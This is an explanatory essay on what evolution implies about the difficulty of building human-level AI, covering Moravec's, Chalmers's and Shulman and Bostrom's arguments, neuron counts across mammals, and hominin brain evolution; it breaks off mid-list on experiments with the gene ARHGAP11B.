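# What evolution tells us about how hard human-level intelligence is to reproduce

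## The argument from evolution and four meanings of "cheap"

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. It has no foresight, yet over roughly four billion years it led from single cells to people. Several philosophers and computer scientists infer that people should be able to build a machine with human-level intelligence, meaning one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain of interest. They reason that if a blind process could produce such intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should manage it too, and probably much faster. This argument goes back at least to the 1970s. A related term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research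 organisation RAND, defines mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

An early version of the argument came from Hans Moravec, then working on computer vision at Stanford. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) noted that intelligence had appeared separately in molluscs such as the octopus and in vertebrates, and compared the prospects for machine intelligence with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote simply that when we find something that evolved, we can be sure that designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. Later works, including the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, have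 continued the comparison with flight.

Moravec's second lesson from flight was that a badly shaped aircraft will get off the ground if its engine is strong enough, and its builders can work out the aerodynamics afterwards. Moravec estimated that the computers of the 1970s were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, that electronics could close the gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow by the next decade. Human equivalence did not arrive by then. Birds were good evidence that flight was possible, but they gave no evidence of when people would achieve it.

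They are also an ambiguous standard of comparison. Moravec thought human designs had far surpassed biological flight within a few decades, but AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared ten machines with two animals and got opposite answers on two measures. The best machine beat the best animal about 50-fold on mass carried times distance per unit of energy, but the best animal won by a factor of around 200 on distance alone per unit of energy.

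At least one early reader disagreed with Moravec about the importance of computing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short note from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, offers no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. It adds that the computers of 1976 could already reach that level if programmed well enough. On this view, the field lacked the right program rather than the computing power Moravec thought was scarce. Evolution's success is compatible with either view.

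The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises. In outline, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons like this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then we can produce artificial intelligence of at least human level before long.

So we will build human-level intelligence before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it. Chalmers uses "before long" loosely, to mean within centuries. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution produced intelligence without using any, so people, who can use theirs, should be quicker.

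Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument: evolution may have had help from a superior intelligence, relied on nonmechanical processes, gone through a history too complex for us ever to duplicate, or had an enormous amount of luck. He proposes adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who suspects outside help or extraordinary luck has to deny the first. This clarifies the argument, but the first premise, which used to be plain biology, now includes a claim about luck that our existence alone cannot settle. The change also doesn't address the worry about an unrepeatable history, because a history can be both intricate and mechanical.

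### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the inference according to whether engineers would copy evolution's method. Their "argument from problem difficulty" leaves the method open:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
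4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long. Shulman and Bostrom treat the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the last, which leaves the two middle premises to examine.

In the "non-hard" case, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, so a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life evolve intelligence at our level. In the hard case, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path connects them, so only one planet with life in 10^1000 evolves such intelligence. In either case, we would find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved, so the second premise does not follow from the first.

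This version of the argument differs from others in relying on a step from evolution to engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nothing in the evolutionary record supports that step. It depends on optimism about human problem-solving, which needs evidence from elsewhere. But anyone optimistic enough to trust engineers with even problems that are extremely hard for blind search doesn't need evolution as a premise. The argument is useful only to people who think engineers are at least roughly as good as natural selection at finding designs, but who wouldn't expect them to solve every problem.

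*What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) offers a possible reason to think engineers would do worse than evolution. It accepts brains as an existence proof and concludes that we will one day build AGI. But it also argues that evolution spent millions of years, with many fortuitous events, finding a good set of inductive biases, which are built-in leanings that make a learner quick to pick up some patterns and slow to pick up others. Trying to evolve intelligence without such biases, it argues, would be much harder than what nature did and might be infeasible. This is a reason to study the brain and borrow from it. Since engineers are free to do that, the argument weakens the inference from evolution to engineers less than it may seem to.

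A more drastic objection came in 2024, when Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they presented as a proof that building a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. This means roughly that the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could finish. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a gap in the proof. The proof requires a learner that can handle practically any pattern of situations and responses that a computer can efficiently generate, including patterns as scrambled as the output of a cipher. Human behaviour is far more orderly; a person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof, with a few words changed, would show that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet,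 a standard collection of labelled images, which neural networks had been sorting well since 2012. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human cognition is tractable, so the premise about engineers remains neither proved nor disproved.

Shulman and Bostrom's other version, the "argument from evolutionary algorithms", does not rely on the engineers' ingenuity. It keeps the claims that evolution produced human intelligence and that doing so was non-hard, and adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that produced us. The computers would run a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best with random changes. If the hardware becomes available, this process should produce human-level intelligence.

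Here the argument depends on its hardware premise, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the premise can support it. A straightforward rerun of evolution would still be infeasible after another century of chips improving at their historical pace, and they could not say how much of the work a clever experimenter might skip. They therefore rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty. Both versions still require that intelligence was not hard to evolve. If it was hard, a faithful rerun would have to cover a vast number of planets.

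### Brains, networks and units of computation

The rest of this subject draws on evidence from biology and computing, and a few terms recur. A neuron is a cell that carries electrochemical signals and passes them to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Much of learning consists of changes in how strongly particular synapses transmit. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, involved in perception, planning and language. Its regular structure interests computer scientists. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) describes a sheet of densely packed columns, grouped into bundles of about 60,000 cells with a thousand times as many connections.

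An artificial neural network is loosely based on this idea. It consists of simple units that add up numbers from other units, and each connection has an adjustable strength, known as a weight or parameter. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, works out how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with further examples, often billions of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict what comes next.

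Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP is the total number of operations, and FLOPS is the number per second. Shulman and Bostrom say a very simple model of one neuron requires about 1,000 FLOPS. Running that model for a day takes about 86 million FLOP, which a machine running a thousand times faster would finish in about a minute and a half.

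### Four costs

People persuaded by the argument from evolution tend to conclude that human-level intelligence is "cheap", a word that can mean at least four things.

Design information is how much a genome or a programmer has to specify before any learning starts. According to *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012), estimates of the useful information in the human genome run from 200 to 800 million bits, or 25 to 100 megabytes. The paper cautions that the smallest algorithm able to learn as well as an average person could be much larger or smaller.

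Search is the work of finding the recipe, and even a short recipe can be very hard to find. There are about 10^301 possible programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to try one by one. Evolution and engineering both get around this by building in stages, as Moravec explained. Suppose a device has 20 parts and each could be any of ten kinds. Testing every combination takes 10^20 trials. If the device can be built from four separately testable sub-assemblies of five parts each, 400,000 trials are enough, though the result will probably be clumsier than the best possible design. Calling intelligence "non-hard" largely means that it can be built in stages like this.

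Computation is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train and run the system. Experience is how much the system must see, read or do to become good at a task. A learner that needs little experience has high sample efficiency, usually because it has a good prior. A prior is whatever knowledge or bias the learner has before it sees data from the task.

A commercial language model needs very little design information, but producing one takes enormous amounts of computation and experience, and a long search for the design. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a 200-line program that trains and runs a small model of the GPT type, the family behind ChatGPT. It uses no outside software libraries, and Karpathy says it contains the "full algorithmic content of what is needed", with everything else being efficiency. But a commercial chatbot also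 has billions of parameters and has trained on trillions of words and word fragments. Karpathy describes the script as the outcome of a decade spent paring such programs down, and other people took decades to find the methods inside it.

So the disagreement in 1976 was over whether the obstacle was computation, as Moravec thought, or search, as the note from McCarthy's files had it. Evidence that lowers the estimate for one of the four requirements may not change the estimates for the others. For example, a small genome limits the amount of design information but doesn't show how many generations it took to evolve.

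### Three claims that are easy to run together

Arguments from the brain to AI often slide between three claims, two about biology and one about machines.

One is that human brains use the same machinery as other primate brains and have more of it. Dean and colleagues call a version of this the scalable cortex hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, scaling up the brain architecture of our closest relatives, perhaps by different factors in different areas, accounts for much, if not all, of the cognitive difference between them and us.

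Another meaning is that the cortex is a general learner. Dean and colleagues treat this separately as the single algorithm hypothesis, the hypothesis that one basic procedure underlies all or most of what the cortex does and runs in many places at once on different inputs. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed something similar in 1978. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay from 2015, extends the idea to the whole brain and contrasts it with the view, popular in evolutionary psychology, that the mind is a collection of evolved modules. Dean and colleagues found the best evidence for the primary sensory areas, where signals from the eyes, ears and skin first reach the cortex. They thought planning and language might well require more sophisticated inference.

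The claim about machines, known as the scaling hypothesis, is that a simple, general neural network is enough, or very nearly enough, for human-level intelligence once the network and its training are large enough. Gwern argued for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), using GPT-3 as evidence. This language model had learned only to predict the next word of internet text, yet it could do some arithmetic, translate, and solve anagrams and verbal analogies when a user showed it examples. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, larger networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once.

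None of these claims entails another. An enlarged primate brain might be a larger set of specialized circuits, in which case its machinery would be ordinary but the cortex would not be a general learner. If the cortex runs a single learning procedure that nobody has written down, the biology could be simple while today's networks fall short at any size. The scaling hypothesis could also be true of machines even if the human brain is full of special-purpose circuits, since an artificial network does not have to work like a brain.

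## Neuron counts in humans, apes, elephants and whales

If the human brain is an enlarged version of other primate brains, it should have roughly as many neurons as the pattern in other primates predicts for its size. For a long time nobody could check this. Textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. When the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues about these numbers in 2007, most thought they had been established long ago, but none could name an original source. Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports the survey in *The Human Brain in Numbers* and says she knew of no direct count of the cells in a whole human brain before 2009.

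### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

The traditional way to count brain cells is stereology. Researchers slice the tissue thinly, count the cells that fall inside small sample frames, and multiply up to the whole. Neurons are unevenly spread, so the answer can go wrong if there are too few frames. In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Lent introduced an alternative, the isotropic fractionator, which removes the unevenness by turning the brain into a uniform liquid. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, applied it to the cortex of a 65-year-old woman. The steps are much the same for any animal:

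1. The researchers preserve the brain, cut it into parts and weigh each part.
2. They grind each part in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact. Since they take each nucleus to stand for one cell, counting nuclei amounts to counting cells.
3. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, bring the liquid to a known volume, shake it, and count the nuclei in about four tiny samples. Multiplying by the total volume gives the number of cells.
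4. They add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein that marks the nuclei of neurons, and examine at least 500 nuclei to find what share are neurons.

By this method, the average human brain has 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells, so the claim that glia outnumber neurons ten to one is false. About 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only about 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total. Herculano-Houzel found that this share of neurons is ordinary for a mammal.

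The counts also undermined the use of brain size as a stand-in for neuron number. The 75-gram brain of the capybara, the largest living rodent, has fewer neurons than the smaller brains of some primates. Many comparative studies had assumed that brains of equal mass have similar numbers of neurons, and so had pooled mammals of all kinds.

### The scaling rules

Within a group of related animals, brain mass M increases with the number of neurons N according to a power law called the neuronal scaling rule, M = c × N^a, where c and a are constants for the group. If a is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the mass, and if a is higher, the mass more than doubles.

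Brain mass grows as a power of the number of neurons. For whole brains, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* gives an exponent of 1.499 for rodents and rabbits together, and *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.130 for primates. A brain with ten times the neurons is therefore about 32 times heavier in the rodent group, but only 13 or 14 times heavier in primates. The difference is larger in the cortex, where *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports exponents of 1.699 for rodents and 1.087 for primates. A cortex with ten times the neurons has about 50 times the volume in rodents and 12 times in primates.

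The difference comes from the size of the neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compares brain tissue to a bowl of peaches. If the peaches are bigger, fewer fit, and counting the stones is enough to work out their average size. In most mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger ones, measured with all their branches. In primates, average size barely changes as the number of neurons grows. Rodents, hoofed mammals and elephants share roughly the same rule for the cortex, so Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues infer that it is ancestral and that primates departed from it.

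A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, would weigh about 36 kg. This estimate comes from an earlier rule fitted to rodents alone, under which a brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh about 45 kg and belong to a 109-tonne animal. Reducing the count to 86 billion multiplies the brain's mass by about 0.86^1.5, or 0.8. A real human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, close to the 1.6 kg given by the primate equation from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, M = e^−21.061 × N^1.130, where M is brain mass in grams and N is the number of neurons.

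The 36 kg figure is doubtful because it extends the rodent rule to a brain nearly 500 times heavier than a capybara's. The equation that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fitted to non-primate mammals, many of them far larger than rodents, gives only about 6 kg. The gap between humans and non-primates remains larger for the cortex alone. Their non-primate equation gives a weight of roughly 20 kg for a cortex with 16 billion neurons, while the human cortex has that many and weighs 1.2 kg.

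### A "scaled-up primate brain"

Herculano-Houzel concluded in 2009 that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". In her view, it has two advantages over the brains of other mammals. It packs neurons compactly, as all primate brains do, and it is the largest primate brain.

The table gives cortical neurons in billions. The last column shows what Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict from brain mass. They use the primate rule for primates and the afrotherian rule for the elephant, which belongs to that group.

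| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons in cortex | Predicted from brain mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| Gorilla | 574 | about 9 (estimate) | 10.3 |
| Orangutan | 422 | about 8 (estimate) | 7.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 | 8.2 |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

On these figures, humans have, if anything, fewer cortical neurons than expected for a primate with our brain mass. The predicted number is one and a half times the actual one. Humans still fit the rule, because it describes brains that differ in size by factors of hundreds or thousands. It can rule out a tenfold excess of neurons in the human brain, but not a change of 30 or 40% in some part of it, which might matter a great deal.

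The prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that takes part in planning, doesn't look unusual by this measure either. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same relation between volume and neuron number there as in most of the rest of the cortex. But a larger share of its neurons sent connections through the white matter, the layer of long-distance wiring below. The researchers studied only one person, so they could not say how much people vary.

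Even a brain of ordinary design needs a lot of energy at this scale. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) cites a figure of about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, nearly the same in the six rodent and primate species compared. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to about 520 kilocalories a day. The brain uses 20 to 25% of resting energy in people, compared with around 8% in monkeys and apes. So a simple way to grow a bigger brain could exist for a long time without any primate being able to get enough energy to support one.

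### The elephant's cerebellum

Elephant brains are about three times as heavy as ours, which was an obvious problem for the idea that neuron number explains human ability. For *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant and counted 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. But 250.7 billion of them, or 97.5%, were in the cerebellum. The cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only about a third as many neurons.

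The team took this as support for the view that cortical neurons matter most. But before the count, they had proposed that ability tracks the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and the elephant has far more of those than humans do. They saved the hypothesis by dropping the cerebellum from it, on the grounds that the elephant's cerebellum is unusual. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, whereas this elephant had 45, and the team suggested that the extra neurons handle the trunk or very low-pitched calls. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and nobody had traced the connections that would confirm it.

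Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, are less willing to leave out the cerebellum. They review evidence that it contributes to working memory, decision-making and social understanding in people, and that its outer parts expanded greatly in apes and humans. In primates, the numbers of cortical and cerebellar neurons increase together, so it is hard to tell which matters by comparing primate species.

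Elephants have about 10,800 neurons under each square millimetre of cortical surface, humans have about 80,000, and squirrel monkeys have about 123,000. These numbers would be roughly equal if evolution enlarged the cortex by adding identical columns side by side. The idea of a scalable cortex may therefore suit primates, but the cortex does not scale by repeating one standard unit across mammals in general.

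### Do whales and dolphins have more?

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology to estimate neuron counts in ten long-finned pilot whales, a large species of dolphin, from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They estimated 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, almost twice the human figure by the same method. They concluded that neuron number cannot explain human superiority, at least over whales and dolphins.

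Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, estimated an even higher count for the killer whale. They multiplied the area and thickness of the cortex by neuron density, using densities from four sites in the brain. Earlier stereological studies had estimated 12.8 billion neurons for the minke whale and 14.9 billion for the harbour porpoise, whose brain is only about a third as heavy as ours.

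By then, Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues had derived a scaling rule from hoofed mammals, the closest living relatives of whales, in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014). The rule implied only about 3 billion cortical neurons for a pilot whale. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues then made the first count of a whale's neurons by the newer method. They divided half of a minke whale's cortex into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in every block and doubled the result. They got 3.2 billion, compared with the 3.4 billion that the rule for non-primate mammals predicts from the mass of the cortex.

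| Species | Stereology or density estimate (billions) | Nuclei count or prediction (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 12.8 | 3.2 (counted) |
| Pilot whale | 37.2 | about 3 (predicted) |
| Killer whale | more than 37 | 4.7 (predicted) |

Ridgway and colleagues acknowledge that the methods agree when researchers take enough samples, and they suspect that the porpoise figure came from counting too few cells. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues make the same criticism of the other studies. The older minke study took 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per frame. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each one represented almost 190 million others. Ridgway and colleagues averaged the densities of the cortical layers without accounting for the outermost layer, which is thick and contains almost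 no neurons.

These are good reasons to distrust the high figures, but they don't fully explain them. Too few samples should make estimates scatter in both directions, yet Mortensen's ten animals ranged from 29 to 46 billion, with none near 3 billion. Both methods give about 90 to 100 billion glial cells in the minke cortex, once blood-vessel cells are subtracted from the newer count, so their results differ mainly in the neuron counts. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the frames were large enough to sample the plentiful glia but too small for the sparse neurons. The methods also identify neurons differently, one by appearance and the other by a stain, which could matter. The team kept the other half of the brain for microscope work, so someone could run a well-sampled stereological count on the same animal.

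For now the lower number is more credible for the minke whale, because the team counted a whole hemisphere and because the rule behind the prediction came first. It rests on one animal, though, and minkes are filter-feeding whales. The species with the most striking claims, pilot whales and killer whales, are dolphins, and their low figures are still predictions. (Herculano-Houzel, an author of the minke study, edits the journal that published it; the journal excluded her from the review.)

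If the high neuron counts for dolphins turn out to be right, anyone who attributes intelligence to neuron number will have to explain why pilot whales are not cleverer than people. Their neurons are more thinly spread than ours, which could slow communication between them, but this can't be the main reason, since a mouse has almost six times as many neurons per milligram of cortex as we do. The extra neurons also don't seem to be needed to run a large body. The minke whale, at around seven tonnes, has only 88 million neurons outside its cortex and cerebellum, compared with about 690 million in a person.

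A better answer is that the neurons themselves differ. Minke whale neurons have shorter branches and fewer spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, than giraffe neurons, even though giraffes have much smaller brains. With fewer synapses, each neuron should combine less information. If dolphins are similar, 37 billion of their neurons might do less than 16 billion of ours. But this would mean that the number of neurons is not enough by itself.

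Dolphins may also be cleverer than they look. They have no hands, and an animal living in the sea can't make fire or keep written records, so we might fail to notice abilities that would be obvious in an ape. This possibility is hard to rule out because nobody has measured what pilot whales can do. Captive bottlenose dolphins can learn to use symbols and judge which of two sets has fewer items, though researchers dispute how much these feats show. But a lack of hands would explain a lack of technology better than it would explain failure on a test designed for flippers. Elephants can manipulate objects with their trunks, and they have no technology comparable to ours either.

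### Which measure predicts ability?

Before reliable neuron counts existed, researchers favoured the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. They reasoned that a larger body needs more brain to run it and that any brain left over is available for thinking. Humans have the highest EQ of any species, at 7 to 8 when compared with mammals in general. Some dolphins exceed 4, the long-finned pilot whale has about 2.4, and the African elephant has 1.3, close to a camel's.

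EQ ranks humans first, which probably explains some of its appeal, but it is a poor guide to the cognitive ability of other species. Capuchin monkeys have much higher EQs than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. EQ also depends on which species are used to calculate the expected brain size. When the sample consists of monkeys and more distant primate relatives, the human brain is within 10% of the expected size. Herculano-Houzel suggests that great apes have unusually large bodies, and that the human brain looks exceptionally large for our body size mainly in comparison with theirs.

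In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues compared several of these measures in a meta-analysis of cognitive performance in non-human primates. Absolute brain size was the best predictor, ahead of EQ. Neuron number could also explain this result, because primate brains gain mass almost in proportion to their neurons, so brain size and neuron number rank primates in nearly the same order. The study also left out humans, the species whose abilities most need explaining.

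To separate the two, researchers have to compare animals from different groups. In these comparisons, absolute brain size is a poor guide to ability. Cows and horses have brains four or five times as large as a macaque's, but few people would rank them above macaques. Herculano-Houzel calls the difference in ability "anecdotally evident", which reflects a problem with much of this literature. Neuron counts have improved a great deal, but comparisons of ability still often rest on general impressions.

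More recent work favours the number of neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the mammalian cortex. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, this is the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive ability found so far across vertebrates, including birds, and the link is closest for regions that combine information from several senses. They place the minke whale between monkeys and great apes based on its neuron count. They did not test any whales, so this ranking is a prediction and cannot serve as evidence for the theory. Mortensen and colleagues think such comparisons between animals of different orders have little value.

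Carnivores could provide a fairer test. According to Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles*, a brown bear's cortex is about ten times the size of a cat's but has about the same number of neurons, roughly 250 million. A golden retriever has 623 million, more than a lion. If performance on suitable tasks depends on the number of cortical neurons, bears should do about as well as cats, and retrievers should do better than both. If it depends on cortex size, bears should do best.

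The primate counts give a reason to doubt that neuron number alone explains differences in intelligence. A gorilla has about five times as many cortical neurons as a macaque, while a person has less than twice as many as a gorilla. If ability simply rose with the count, gorillas and macaques should differ much more than people and gorillas do, yet only people developed language and science. Defenders of neuron number can answer that ability rises slowly until some threshold and then quickly, or that a modest advantage in learning builds up over generations once people can teach one another. Either explanation could be true, but the counts alone don't establish it.

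The counts are good evidence that evolution made the human brain without a new way of packing neurons, and that people have more cortical neurons than any other primate. This removes one reason for thinking that human intelligence needed a rare design. But the counts don't show that enlarging an ape's brain would be enough to produce a human mind. Researchers grind up every connection between the cells to count the nuclei, so the counts leave out wiring. Two brains with the same number of neurons could be wired quite differently.

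## What changed in the brain after the split from chimpanzees

Fossils, genes and laboratory-grown tissue give some idea of how the human brain evolved and how much an ape's brain had to change to produce it, whereas neuron counts only compare finished brains. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor some six million years ago, so their lineages have been separate for about 1% of the time that animals have existed.

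### Brain volumes in the fossil record

Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers estimate their size from the volume inside fossil skulls. In primates, this volume in millilitres almost equals the brain's mass in grams. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists average volumes for the hominins, which are humans and their extinct relatives on our side of the split. The table shows a selection, with the range for *Homo naledi* taken from *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026).

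| Species | Approximate date (years ago) | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.8–1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.5–0.1 million | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000–241,000 | 465–610 (range) | 3 |
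| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 | 426 | 1 |
| Neanderthals | until 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | before 12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | present | 1,330 | over 500 |

Chimpanzee brains average 405 ml. *Sahelanthropus* had a smaller brain than that, and the brain of *Australopithecus afarensis* was only about 10% larger, so hominin brains hardly grew in the first half of the period since the split. They then tripled in size within about three million years.

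Researchers disagree about how steadily brains grew. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped skulls into intervals of 100,000 years and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change between them. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls species by species, allowed for body size, and found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. Neither pattern looks like a single leap. Tattersall and colleagues add that brains grew separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*, which makes a single lucky mutation an unlikely cause.

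The pace was also ordinary. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, almost exactly the rate biologists measure in living animals. In people today, a standard deviation is roughly a tenth of the average volume, so each step would be about 1.5%. Around 75 such steps in the same direction would triple brain size, but the real tripling took more than 100,000 generations, so most of the steps must have cancelled out. This calculation is crude, because a population under constant selection can run out of useful variation. Still, it suggests that evolution had plenty of ways to make brains bigger, and that the benefits of a bigger brain usually didn't outweigh the drawbacks.

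*Homo floresiensis* is one of two species in the table that don't fit the trend. It stood about a metre tall, had a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), it made sophisticated tools. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as some researchers think, its lineage lost half its brain volume but kept making tools.

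*Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain less than half the size of ours. Yet Cofran and colleagues report that part of its frontal lobe, which living people use in speech and toolmaking, had a human-like arrangement. They also argue that it carried its dead into the dark chambers of a cave, perhaps by firelight. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* (2025) takes this as evidence that complex behaviour did not require a large brain. Other researchers dispute the further claim that *Homo naledi* dug graves, and even a burial would not show that it had language or could improve its technology over generations. The safer conclusion is that a brain's layout can change without much growth, and that small-brained hominins could survive for a long time while large-brained ones also existed.

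Brain size also matches the archaeological record poorly. Australopiths were making stone tools by about 2.8 million years ago, and their brains did not grow noticeably afterwards. People today have brains about 11% smaller than those of Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*, who had no farms or writing.

### How a small change makes a larger cortex

A fetus builds its cortex in stages, and a small change at an early stage multiplies through the later ones.

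1. The cortex begins as a sheet of founder cells. Each founder divides into two more founders, so every round of division doubles the pool.
2. The founders turn into radial glia, the stem cells of the developing brain. A radial glial cell typically divides into a copy of itself and a more specialised daughter, called a basal progenitor, which moves outwards.
3. Basal progenitors can divide several more times before their descendants become neurons.
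4. The neurons settle into layers, the deep ones first and the upper ones later.

Suppose a brain starts with F founder cells, these double k times, and each resulting cell produces m neurons. The total is F × 2^k × m neurons. One more round of doubling gives twice as many neurons without new genetic instructions for building or wiring them. More divisions by basal progenitors, or a longer period of neuron production, would raise m instead.

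People have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, so in principle a single extra doubling could produce the difference. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, calculates that a human fetus has to make eight billion extra neurons over a production period of 112 days, or almost three million extra an hour.

The stage at which the extra divisions happen affects the shape of the cortex. Extra founders make the sheet wider, while extra basal progenitors mainly thicken its upper layers. The human cortex is no thicker than that of other great apes, so Lancaster favours the early stage. Organoids, which are balls of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across that researchers grow from stem cells, provide some support. Founders take longer to turn into radial glia in human organoids than in chimpanzee or gorilla organoids, which leaves more time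 for doubling. Researchers could reproduce the difference by altering the activity of one gene, *ZEB2*.

### Experiments on human-specific genes

*ARHGAP11B*, the best-studied gene that only humans have, acts on basal progenitors. It arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, and a later point mutation gave it its present effect.

In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022) put the gene ARHGAP11B into chimpanzee brain organoids. Within two days, basal progenitors rose from roughly 10% to 20% of the treated cells' descendants. When the team blocked the gene's protein in human organoids, basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level. They conclude that the gene was essential to the growth of the human cortex.

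Work in whole animals points the same way:

- In mouse embryos, extra *ARHGAP11B* increased basal progenitors and, in half the cases, folded a cortex that is normally smooth, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* (2021).
- In ferrets, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found that neuron production lasted longer and the upper layers gained neurons.
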